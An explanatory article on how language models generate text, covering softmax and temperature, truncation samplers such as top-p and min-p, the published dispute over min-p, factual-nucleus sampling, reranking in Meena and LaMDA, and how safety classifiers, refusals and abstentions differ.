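# Sampling, reranking and refusing during language model generation

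## How a language model writes a response one token at a time

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude use these predictions to write replies one small piece of text at a time. The network supplies only probabilities, which other software uses to choose each piece. The software's designers can make that choice more or less random. They can also have the model write several replies and keep the best one, return nothing when none is good enough, or cut off a reply that has started to go wrong. Designers use largely the same methods to improve answers and to keep models from giving dangerous help.

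### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, and a model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can read and write. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) explain in *Large Language Models* how byte-pair encoding, a widely used method, builds that list. The method starts with single characters, adds the most frequent pair of neighbours to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats. In their toy example, "abcababc" becomes "dcddc" when d replaces ab, and then "ede" when e replaces dc. On English text from the internet, the method expands roughly a hundred symbols into a vocabulary on the order of 10,000 tokens, in which most common words are single tokens.

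At each step the model reads the prefix, meaning the prompt plus whatever part of the response exists so far, and computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be positive or negative, and only the differences between logits matter. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

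p(i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V)]

Here z_i is the logit of token i and V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the prefix is "The cat slept on the" and, to keep the arithmetic short, only four tokens could follow:

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 |
| bed | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| floor | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| piano | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

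The third column adds up to about 11.48, and each probability is that row's share of the total. A gap of one between two logits makes one token 2.72 times as likely as the other, so "sofa" is about 20 times as likely as "piano". Adding 5 to all four logits would not change the probabilities. Software that always picks the most likely token would write "sofa" every time, while software that draws at random, in proportion to the probabilities, would write "piano" about once in 31 tries. Settings such as temperature and truncation change the probabilities before the draw.

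At each step, a language model spreads some of the probability over a long tail of unlikely tokens. In *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026) ran ten small open models over ten books and sorted the 2,000 highest logits at each step. The logits fell almost in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank, with a slope of about 1.4 to 1.7. If a line with slope 1.5 continued to the end of a 50,000-token vocabulary, the 100 likeliest tokens would hold about 93% of the probability and the other 49,900 would share about 7%. Although each of these 49,900 tokens is unlikely, sampling from the full distribution would pick one of them about once every 14 tokens.

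### From one token to a whole response

Once the software has picked a token, it appends it to the prefix and the model computes a fresh set of logits. This goes on until the model produces a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of the whole response follows from the product rule: multiply the probability of the first token, given the prompt, by that of the second, given the prompt and the first token, and so on to the end. In symbols, for a prompt x and a response of T tokens,

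P(y_1 … y_T | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_T | x, y_1 … y_{T−1})

If the model draws "bed" (0.24), then a full stop (say 0.5), then the end marker (say 0.9), the response has a probability of about 0.11. The product shrinks quickly with length. A 200-token reply has a probability of less than one in a billion even if each token had a probability of 0.9. To avoid working with such tiny numbers, programs usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities.

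The step-by-step procedure also explains why a response takes time. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for generating text from trained models, divides the work into two phases. In the first, called "prefill", the model processes the prompt and stores its intermediate results. In the second, it reuses those results to produce the response. Each new token depends on the one before, so a 300-token reply normally takes 300 passes through the model in a row, unless it uses a shortcut such as having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check.

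Ordinary decoding, which turns next-token probabilities into text, never changes a token after choosing it. If a model draws "piano", it can continue with "stool" or add a sentence that corrects the first, but "piano" stays in the prefix and influences everything after it. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025), from Meta's research group FAIR, calls this process "irrevocable" and attributes the build-up of errors over a text to it. Its method revisits a short window of recent tokens and redraws some of them. *Reviser* (2026) describes models that can delete tokens. In 3,000 test continuations, its self-correcting models deleted about three times for every hundred new tokens. Because the deleted tokens were mostly improbable, the paper treats the result as local tidying and not as evidence of better text.

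Diffusion language models instead start from a fully masked text and fill it in over several passes. They can change an early token in a later pass, but each pass reprocesses the entire sequence, as *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains. In practice, standard diffusion models do not use the ability to revise tokens well. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) attributes this to training that never teaches them to distinguish correct from incorrect visible tokens. Left-to-right models have dominated the field for the past half-decade, according to Baptista and colleagues. With such a model, taking back a bad sentence requires a mechanism outside ordinary decoding.

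### Four places to intervene

A system built around the model can act on the prompt, on the choice of the next token, on an unfinished response, or on finished candidates (several responses to the same prompt). If it acts later, it has more text to evaluate but has generally used more computation.

A check on the prompt covers the complete request, which can include much more than the user typed. The classifiers on Anthropic's Fable models also review files, web search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Such a check takes one classifier pass and can add a short wait before the first token. If it blocks the request, it saves all the computation of generating a response. But because there is no response to examine yet, it may be impossible to tell whether a question about household poisons would lead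 to a safety leaflet or a recipe for poison.

Changing how the software picks the next token takes the least computation of any intervention, because the model has already computed the logits and the software only has to rearrange them. It takes more if a second model has to supply its own scores at every step. The software can use the prefix and the full list of possible next tokens, but it has no information about where the sentence is heading. Many developers can reach a model only through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the provider's, and Welleck and colleagues note that providers increasingly withhold next-token probabilities, partly for security. OpenAI's API returns log probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, according to its reference page *Chat*. Outside developers are therefore mostly limited to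 the settings that the provider exposes.

A check on an unfinished response can use the prompt and part of the answer, but not the ending. Checking often also means more calls to the scorer. A system that writes eight candidates in ten stages and scores each one after every stage calls its scorer 80 times, compared with eight times if it scores only the finished texts. Users of chat products also expect to see text as the model produces it. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a safety check needs the complete text, the product must either make the user wait for the check or show the reply immediately and risk displaying something harmful. A streaming classifier, which scores the response while the model is writing it, avoids most of the wait. In the paper's measurements, such classifiers took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, which was between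 a quarter and nearly all of the time that Llama 3 8B, a small open model, needed for one token, and less than a tenth of the time that the 70-billion-parameter version needed. Stopping a response partway through still wastes the text the model has already written.

Once candidates are finished, a system can judge and compare complete answers. Best-of-n, for example, draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Token use also grows fastest with this approach. According to Welleck and colleagues, n candidates take n times the input and output tokens of a single reply, plus n calls to the scorer. With a 500-token prompt, 300-token replies and 16 candidates, the model processes 8,000 input tokens and generates 4,800. If the scorer is also a language model, it handles another 12,816 tokens, because it processes each prompt and reply and outputs a one-token score. The total is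 about 25,600 tokens, 32 times the 800 for one unscored reply. Actual computation can be lower because the candidates can share the processing of the prompt. Running them in parallel keeps the delay close to the time needed for the longest candidate plus scoring, but the user sees nothing until the system has chosen a response.

### Scorers and their two errors

To choose among candidates, or to stop one, a system needs a scorer, which is any model or rule that gives a candidate a number. A scorer can be a set of tests that a computer program must pass, or the language model's own probability for a response. A reward model is a scorer trained on human or AI judgements of which response is better. A verifier estimates the probability that an answer is correct, which suits mathematics and code. A safety classifier scores how likely a request or response is to break a policy, and the system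 typically blocks anything above a chosen threshold.

These numbers only approximate what the user cares about. Welleck and colleagues use a reward function to approximate what the user would find acceptable, and a scorer to approximate the reward function. A scorer can therefore mark down something acceptable or pass something unacceptable. In a safeguard, blocking an acceptable request or response is a false positive, and letting an unacceptable one through is a miss. In a ranking of candidates, the same errors move a good answer down the list or a bad one to the top.

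Kavumba and colleagues' main streaming classifier missed 4.9% of 813 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 4.5% of a separate set of harmless ones. The wording of the harmless set closely resembles unsafe requests, so the false positive rate on everyday traffic is probably lower. The team also showed that reducing one type of error can increase the other. They created their training labels by sampling several possible continuations of each partial response and averaging the harm scores. When they used the most harmful continuation instead, misses fell to 3.8% and false positives rose to 6.8%. With the least harmful continuation, misses rose to 8.6% and false positives fell to 4.1%.

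Even a low false positive rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. If 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones.

### Three ways to get no answer

A user who asks for something and does not get it will probably say that the AI refused. That covers three different events.

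The model may have written the refusal itself. In that case, it generates "I can't help with that" one token at a time, like any other response, because training has made those tokens likely after certain prompts. If the software samples and the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.64, like "sofa" above, more than a third of new draws will start with a different token. OpenAI provides a separate field for refusal messages that the model generates, while Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* lists them as standard text responses.

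A response may also have stopped because a classifier intervened, regardless of what the main model was about to write. Anthropic's API then reports "refusal" as the stop reason, and OpenAI's reports "content_filter" when its filters have removed content. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the stop can come before any output or partway through, and developers should discard a partial response. The same page says that harmless cybersecurity, biology and machine learning work can trigger the classifiers. Sending the request to the same model again usually brings another refusal, so Anthropic recommends falling back to a different Claude model. Developers can easily overlook these refusals because they arrive as successful responses and do not show up in error rates.

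A system abstains when it has generated one or more candidates, scored them, and found none that meets its standard. This has nothing to do with policy, and the request may be entirely innocent. More samples, a stronger model or a person might still produce an answer. Welleck and colleagues describe a related arrangement, FrugalGPT, in which a cheap model answers first and a learned score determines whether to call a more expensive one. A model that writes "I don't know" may look the same to the user, but it can do so without a scorer. None of the five finish reasons in OpenAI's reference or the refusal types Anthropic lists stands for abstention, so developers who build a system that abstains have to report abstentions to users themselves.

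## From the likeliest text to sampled text, since 2018

The oldest way of choosing the next token uses no randomness. In 2018, systems for translating or summarising text mostly searched for the output with the highest probability under the model. Greedy decoding, the simplest search, takes the most likely token at every step. If "sofa" is the most likely token after "The cat slept on the", greedy decoding always writes "sofa".

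Greedy decoding can still miss the most likely complete text. Suppose the most likely continuation after "sofa" has a probability of 0.25 and the one after "bed" has 0.8. The text with "sofa" has a probability of 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16, and the text with "bed" has 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.19. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts. At each step it extends all of them by every possible token, adds up the log probabilities, and keeps the b most likely texts, where b is the beam width. With a width of two, it would keep both "sofa" and "bed" and find the more likely text.

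This works reasonably well in translation, where the source sentence fixes most of the content, but less well for stories and articles. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a width of 32 soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university.

### Why the likeliest text repeats itself

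For their main experiment, Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens, and collected 5,000 passages per method. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also calculated perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the model. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was about as uncertain as if choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. A third measure, HUSE, combines human ratings with the model's probabilities. A score near 1 means that a classifier can hardly distinguish the generated texts from human ones.

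| Method | Perplexity | Repetitive passages | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Greedy decoding got stuck repeating phrases in nearly three quarters of its passages. The team traced this to a feedback loop in which each repetition of a phrase raises the probability that the model will repeat it again. People often use words to which the model assigns fairly low probabilities, perhaps because, as the team suggests, they avoid stating the obvious. If that is right, searching harder for the most probable text makes the result less like human writing.

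The team doubted that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem. Later results partly support this doubt. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) used the same code to measure repetition in models of five sizes. Under greedy decoding, repetition fell from 59% for a model with 126 million parameters to 16% for one with 530 billion. Top-p sampling kept it below 1% at every size.

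GPT-2's continuations sampled from the full distribution rarely looped, but they became nonsensical. One included an invented animal called the "umidauda". This happens because the distribution has a long tail of unlikely tokens. The software regularly draws one, and the model then has to continue from it.

### Temperature and truncation

There are two common remedies. Temperature makes the whole distribution sharper or flatter, and truncation removes the tail before the draw.

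To apply a temperature T, the software divides every logit by T before the softmax:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_V / T)]

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and favours the top token. A temperature above 1 narrows them. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. For the four-token example with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities are:

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
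|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.865 | 0.644 | 0.455 |
| bed | 0.117 | 0.237 | 0.276 |
| floor | 0.016 | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| piano | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.102 |

At a temperature of 2, "piano" comes up about once in ten draws instead of once in 31. But lowering the temperature never reduces a probability to zero, so a long tail of unlikely words can still make the text worse at moderate settings.

Truncation sets some tokens' probabilities to zero. The software decides which tokens to keep, divides their probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1 again, and draws from those tokens. The four best-known rules differ only in where they set the cutoff. The last three columns show how many of the four tokens each rule keeps if the software applies the temperature first.

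| Rule | Which tokens it keeps | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | the k likeliest | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | every token with p(i) ≥ b × p_max | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | every token with z_i ≥ z_max − nσ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Here p_max and z_max are the probability and logit of the most likely token, and σ is the standard deviation of all the logits, about 1.12 in this example.

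Top-k became popular in 2018, when Fan, Lewis and Dauphin used it to generate stories. Its weakness is that k, the number of tokens it keeps, is the same at every step. After "The capital of France is", only one next token is sensible, but a k of 40 allows 39 others. There may be hundreds of sensible nouns after "She walked into the", and the same k excludes most of them.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which varies the number of tokens kept by adding the likeliest ones until their total probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "sofa" and "bed" add up to 0.881, so top-p also keeps "floor" but drops "piano". At a temperature of 2, the first three tokens add up to only 0.898, so it keeps "piano" too. Top-p had the best HUSE score in their comparison, although top-k with an unusually high k of 640 came close. Truncated text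 initially scored near zero on HUSE even though human raters liked it, so the team mixed a little of the full distribution back in before calculating these scores.

Min-p, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) presented in *Turning Up the Heat*, instead sets the cut-off as a fraction of the top token's probability. If that fraction is a tenth, few tokens pass when the model is confident. In one of their examples, the model has to complete a definition of a rainbow, and "light" has a probability of 98.3%, which a temperature of 3 lowers to 34.4%. At that temperature, top-p still allows "water" and "moisture", while min-p allows only "light" and "sunlight".

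Min-p also loosens as the temperature rises. After temperature scaling, a token stays if exp((z_i − z_max)/T) ≥ b, or equivalently if exp(z_i − z_max) ≥ b^T. With b = 0.1, a token needs at least a tenth of the most likely token's original probability at a temperature of 1, but only a thousandth at a temperature of 3.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, avoided this by working on the logits. Dividing all logits by T also divides their maximum and standard deviation by T, so T cancels out and the same tokens survive at every temperature. Temperature then controls only how evenly the software draws among them. With Llama 3 8B at a temperature of 3, the method scored 74.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 14.8% for min-p and zero for top-p. But greedy decoding scored 81.3%, and top-nσ's best result at any temperature was 82.0%. The method largely prevented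 the damage that a high temperature does, rather than making the model better at mathematics.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, object that σ depends on the whole vocabulary, including thousands of tokens irrelevant to the context. Their rule sorts the logits, finds the steepest drop near the top, and discards the tokens below it. This rule, too, keeps the same tokens at every temperature.

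### The dispute over min-p

Baker invented min-p and shared it with hobbyists who run open models, and popular software libraries soon included it. The paper on min-p became one of the highest-rated submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. It reported that min-p produced better and more varied text than top-p, especially at high temperatures.

The paper's benchmark results mostly show how quickly the alternatives to min-p lose accuracy as the temperature rises. On GSM8K at a temperature of 1.5, Mistral 7B answered 18.4% of the problems correctly with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. At 0.7, the scores were 35.2% and 36.1%, so anyone who wanted correct answers would have done better to lower the temperature. On GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, min-p led by 24.6% to 0.5% at a temperature of 3, but random guessing would score about 25%.

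*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalyzed the data from the original human study, in which 54 people had rated stories for quality and diversity. The original paper compared min-p with top-p. The raters had also scored plain temperature sampling, but the first versions of the paper left out those scores, which made up a third of the total. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with both alternatives on both measures at three temperatures, using the settings meant to give diverse text. Min-p was significantly better in five of the 12 tests, and in one of 12 after a correction for the number of tests. The original paper had pooled everything into a single test, including a condition in which top-p used a p of 0.1. That setting is close to greedy decoding, and raters gave its stories very low marks for diversity.

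Their second objection is that min-p was tuned more than the methods it was compared with. A method that gets more attempts at finding good settings will tend to have a better top score, even when the methods are equally good. For the creative writing comparison, the min-p team had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain sampling. The critics therefore ran GSM8K on nine models, most of them in both base and instruction-tuned versions, at 31 temperatures and with six settings for each truncation rule. When every method got the same number of attempts, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the rest. In a rerun with a different prompt format, min-p scored higher on two of 12 models.

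Nguyen and colleagues revised their paper, adding the missing ratings, withdrawing a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, and thanking two of the critics. They kept their conclusion and defended comparing methods at the same temperature, since users often pick a temperature first.

Much of the disagreement depends on that choice. At a fixed high temperature, min-p clearly helps some models that otherwise do badly, but the advantage mostly disappears when each method uses its own best temperature. A high temperature is worth using only if it produces useful variety, for instance when a system needs several different candidates to choose from. Nguyen and colleagues found that across 20 settings per method on GSM8K, min-p gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than top-p. The critics' accuracy tests do not address this result, which comes from a single model, Mistral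 7B. In the human ratings, however, Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p's advantages appeared mainly where all the scores were lower than at ordinary temperatures.

### Thirteen models at ordinary temperatures

Most of this evidence comes from temperatures that few products use. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) lists default temperatures from 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.0 for the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs. To test whether truncation matters in that range, La Rosa ran 13 open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question. Items, prompts, length limits and grading stayed the same. La Rosa also ran ten of the models under eight decoding configurations: greedy decoding, plain temperature sampling, and six versions of top-k, top-p, min-p and top-nσ.

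Raising the temperature hurt some models much more than others. Between 0.7 and 1.3, six of the 13 models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro under plain sampling, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six scored lower because the share of their responses that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points. They did not give more wrong answers. In a sample of Llama 3.1 8B's responses that hit the limit, all those generated at 1.3 had turned into gibberish, while all those generated at 0.7 were coherent but too long.

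Further training of a base model can change how fragile it is. Hermes 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B share a base model, but Hermes lost 19 points and Llama lost 38. La Rosa also saw the collapse when running the official weights of a smaller Llama model in different software, so a software bug or compressed weights are unlikely to be the cause.

Truncation helped only where accuracy had already begun to fall. On six robust models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the largest gain over plain sampling was 3.3 points, and the statistical upper bound on the largest gain was 9 points. At 1.0, Llama 3.1 8B had already lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro, and min-p and top-nσ each raised its accuracy by about 11. At 1.3, every truncation rule improved the fragile models, and the best rule for each model and test brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7, though lowering the temperature would have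 had much the same effect.

These results are consistent with both sides of the min-p dispute, but the study used few questions and small models. Each test had only 50 questions, with three attempts at each. The MMLU-Pro questions were the first 50 in the file, all about business, although a second set from all 14 subjects again showed a much larger drop for Llama 3.1 8B than for two other models. The models had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters and ran without extended reasoning, so the results may not carry over to the far larger models behind today's chat products. La Rosa also measured only accuracy, whereas truncation rules were originally meant for open-ended writing.

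### Why truncation leaves false and harmful text in place

All four rules use only the model's own scores. They can remove improbable tokens, which are often bad, but none of them checks whether a statement is true or an instruction is dangerous.

In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved that cutting off tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a "nonzero true probability". Here "true" refers to the distribution of text that the model is trained to imitate, so the guarantee is that each remaining token could have come next in such text. It does not guarantee factual accuracy, because people also write falsehoods, which have nonzero probability too.

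Suppose a model is completing "Barack Obama was born in" and gives "1961" a probability of 0.6 and "1962" a probability of 0.2. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps both, and so does min-p with b = 0.1. Among draws that pick one of these two years, one in four is wrong. A stricter setting would remove "1962", but only because the model gives the right answer a higher probability. All four rules keep the most likely token, so if that token is false, stricter truncation makes the error more likely. Lee and colleagues give an example from greedy decoding, where their largest model named Gayle Forman as the author of a novel by Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar fiction.

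The same reasoning applies to refusals. If a model asked for something dangerous starts to refuse with probability 0.95 and starts to comply with probability 0.05, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 removes the second option, and the refusal becomes certain at that step. If the probabilities were reversed, the same setting would remove the refusal. Truncation strengthens whichever tendency training made more likely. Once a harmful answer has begun, its next words may well be the most probable ones, in which case no probability threshold will stop it.

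### Factual-nucleus sampling

Lee and colleagues tried to make sampling itself more factual. They started from the idea that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early. Almost anything can follow a full stop, but after "Samuel Witwer's father is" only a few continuations are true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore uses top-p with a value that shrinks as the sentence goes on. For the t-th token of a sentence,

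p_t = max{ω, p × λ^(t−1)}

where λ is the rate of decay and ω is a floor. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the value is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth, and it reaches the floor at the twelfth. After each full stop it goes back to 0.9.

To test the method, the team had a model with 1.3 billion parameters continue true and false statements, and compared the results with Wikipedia. Their main measure was the share of named entities, such as people, places and dates, that did not appear in the relevant article. They also checked how many continuations a sentence from Wikipedia supported. The results for true opening statements were:

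| Method | Entities not in the article | Supported continuations | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Greedy decoding | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

Factual-nucleus sampling closed about four fifths of the gap in entity errors between top-p and greedy decoding, and its text was far more varied than greedy decoding's. Its text was somewhat less diverse than top-p's and much more repetitive, with a repetition rate of 7.1% against 0.2%. Lowering p also reduces errors, but factual-nucleus sampling made fewer at the same level of diversity. Changing the model made more difference than changing the sampler. With plain top-p, the 530-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 33.3%. Extra training on Wikipedia lowered that to 18.3%, and adding factual-nucleus sampling lowered it further,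 to 14.5%. The measure is rough, since a correct name counts as an error if it is missing from the one article used to check it.

Later researchers looked for better signals of when to lower p than position in the sentence. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *REAL Sampling*, trained a small model to predict when a large one is likely to hallucinate, and lowered p at those points. On Lee and colleagues' benchmark, this improved both factuality and diversity compared with ordinary top-p. *Odysseus Navigates the Sirens' Song* (2025) presents another adaptive method with the same two goals, and still describes the usual sampling methods as often bad for factual accuracy.

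Tests on a chat model gave less encouraging results for factual-nucleus sampling. In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) put 1,000 questions from five fields to Llama 2-Chat 7B and used GPT-4 to look for false statements in the responses. In science, 41% of responses contained at least one with factual-nucleus sampling, compared with about 49% for both greedy decoding and top-p with p = 0.5. In biomedicine, factual-nucleus sampling did better than top-p but worse than greedy decoding. In finance, education and general questions, top-p had the lowest rate of the three, although greedy decoding had been the most factual method in the 2022 experiments. The team also found that the new methods were sensitive to their settings. Giving the model web search results reduced the share of responses with false statements in all five fields, by 5 to 24 percentage points.

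## Choosing among several finished replies, since 2019

Reranking, which means scoring several finished candidates and returning the best one, can catch errors that no rule for picking tokens would. It helps only if at least one candidate is good and the scorer can pick it out.

### Checking summaries against the article

Summarization is a natural use for reranking, because the scorer can compare each candidate with the source text. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) first had crowdworkers check 100 news summaries from each of three systems. The two newest systems made factual errors in 26% and 25% of their summaries. An older system, which copied more of its wording from the article, made them in 8%. One summary wrongly described Prince George as about to give birth, because the system had joined his name to a clause about his mother.

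The team reasoned that everything in a summary should follow from the article. An entailment model estimates the probability that one sentence follows from another. For a summary S with n sentences, the score was

σ(S) = (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_n) / n

where m_j is the highest probability, over all sentences in the article, that the article sentence entails summary sentence j.

One experiment compared five entailment models on 200 articles, each with five alternative summaries. For 107 articles, the five included both correct and incorrect summaries, so a perfect scorer would always have chosen a correct one. The summarising system's own first choice was wrong in 42.1% of these cases. Using an entailment model to choose instead raised the error rate with two of the models, to 45.8% and 51.4%, and lowered it slightly with two others, to 39.3% and 38.3%. Only the newest model, Google's BERT, lowered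 it substantially, to 28.0%.

The gain disappeared on new articles. The team did not have its BERT scorer at that point, so it reranked 100 candidates per article with one of the models that had helped slightly. The share of wrong summaries rose from 26% to 29%. Reranking corrected 11 summaries but replaced 14 correct ones with wrong ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

Falke and colleagues suggest that the entailment models did poorly because they had learned from kinds of text other than news and because they tended to accept any sentence that shared many words with the source. One article reported that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. All five models gave a probability of at least 96% to a candidate sentence saying that the house "was built for inspection". In 373 pairs of one correct and one incorrect sentence,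 the best model scored the incorrect sentence higher 32.4% of the time, and people chose it 16.1% of the time.

Because the formula averages the sentence scores, it can rank a summary with a false sentence above a correct one. For example, a summary with two sentences at 0.99 and a false one at 0.10 scores 0.69, while a correct summary whose three sentences each score 0.65 gets only 0.65.

Researchers developed better scorers within a year. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) introduced a score based on question answering that beat the entailment models on the same 373 pairs. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) introduced a method that checks the grammatical links within a sentence one by one, and it came close to human performance. *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation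 Models* (2020) improved on the 2019 results just by training entailment models on harder examples. Much of the original failure was therefore due to the scorers. However, picking the better of two sentences is easier than picking the best of 100 summaries.

### Meena's most probable reply

A chatbot often has no source text to check a reply against. Google's Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, instead ranked its replies by the probability it assigned to each. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, drew 20 replies at a temperature of 0.88 and returned the most probable one. In their published examples, they divided each reply's log probability by its number of tokens so that length alone did not lower a reply's rank.

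Beam search also looks for probable text, but its candidates are less varied than sampled ones. For the question "Why do you like the ocean?", seven of beam search's top ten replies were variants of "I don't like the ocean, I love it". The sampled replies mentioned snorkelling, a childhood in the desert and the smell of the sea.

Crowdworkers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and the team averaged the two percentages. Sense alone would have been a poor measure, since a bot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" is judged to make sense 70% of the time. Choosing from 20 samples rather than taking one raised the average by about 10 points, but replies chosen from 400 samples made less sense than those chosen from 20. The team does not explain the drop. A plausible cause is that with more samples, the chosen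 reply gets closer to the most probable one, which beam search looks for.

Removing bad candidates helped more than adjusting the sampler. Switching to top-k sampling raised the score in live conversations from 72% to 74%. In about a third of conversations, the model had repeated an earlier turn. A rule that deleted such candidates then raised the score to 79%, compared with 86% for people. The final version also had a classifier that discarded potentially offensive candidates.

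### LaMDA's filter and ranking

Google's next chatbot, LaMDA, replaced likelihood with scores that it had learned from human ratings. *LaMDA* (2022) describes a model with up to 137 billion parameters that both writes the candidates and scores them. It produces a reply in five steps:

1. The model writes several candidates. The version without extra training, which served as a baseline, wrote 16 and ranked them by likelihood and length.
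2. The software adds the name of a quality, such as "SENSIBLE" or "UNSAFE", to the end of each candidate, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each rating. The model has already processed the reply, so a score costs only a few extra tokens.
3. The software drops every candidate whose safety score falls below a threshold.
4. It ranks the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting) and keeps the top one.
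5. The model can then send queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and rewrite the draft to fit the results.

In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the draft claimed that she inspired the painter Joan Miró. But Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s, when Miró was about 80 and had long been famous. No search result supported the claim, and the final reply instead mentioned that she practiced Japanese flower arrangement, which one result described.

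The safety score was trained on crowdworkers' ratings of 48,000 turns of conversation, including some in which people tried to provoke the model. On 1,458 test turns, the trained versions were clearly safer than the untrained ones at every size, while enlarging an untrained model made it little safer. LaMDA's replies still fell well short of those written by crowdworkers. The team measured groundedness on replies that made claims about the outside world. Known sources supported 73.2% of these replies, and 65% cited a source where one was needed.

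Reranking accounts for only part of these results. The team also used the scorers to filter 2.5 million turns of training dialogue down to 800,000 good ones, then trained the model on those. Groundedness rose after this training and again after the model learned to search. Search did not prevent every error. In one sample conversation, LaMDA correctly wrote that Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, but two turns later it wrote that he had brought back moon rocks.

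### Filtering compared with adding the scores

LaMDA's designers could have added safety to the ranking formula as a fourth term. The result would have been quite different. Suppose there are three candidates, the safety threshold is 0.8, and "quality" is LaMDA's weighted sum, which can reach 5:

| Candidate | P(safe) | Quality | Quality + P(safe) | Quality + 20 × P(safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 4.60 | 5.00 | 12.60 |
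| B | 0.95 | 3.60 | 4.55 | 22.60 |
| C | 0.99 | 2.95 | 3.94 | 22.75 |

The filter removes A and returns B. Adding the quality and safety scores returns A, because its one-point lead in quality outweighs its much lower chance of being safe. Multiplying safety by 20 before adding returns C, which is duller than B and only marginally safer. Any weight between about 2 and 16 would select B, but that range would change with other candidates. A filter applies the same minimum safety score every time and ignores differences above it.

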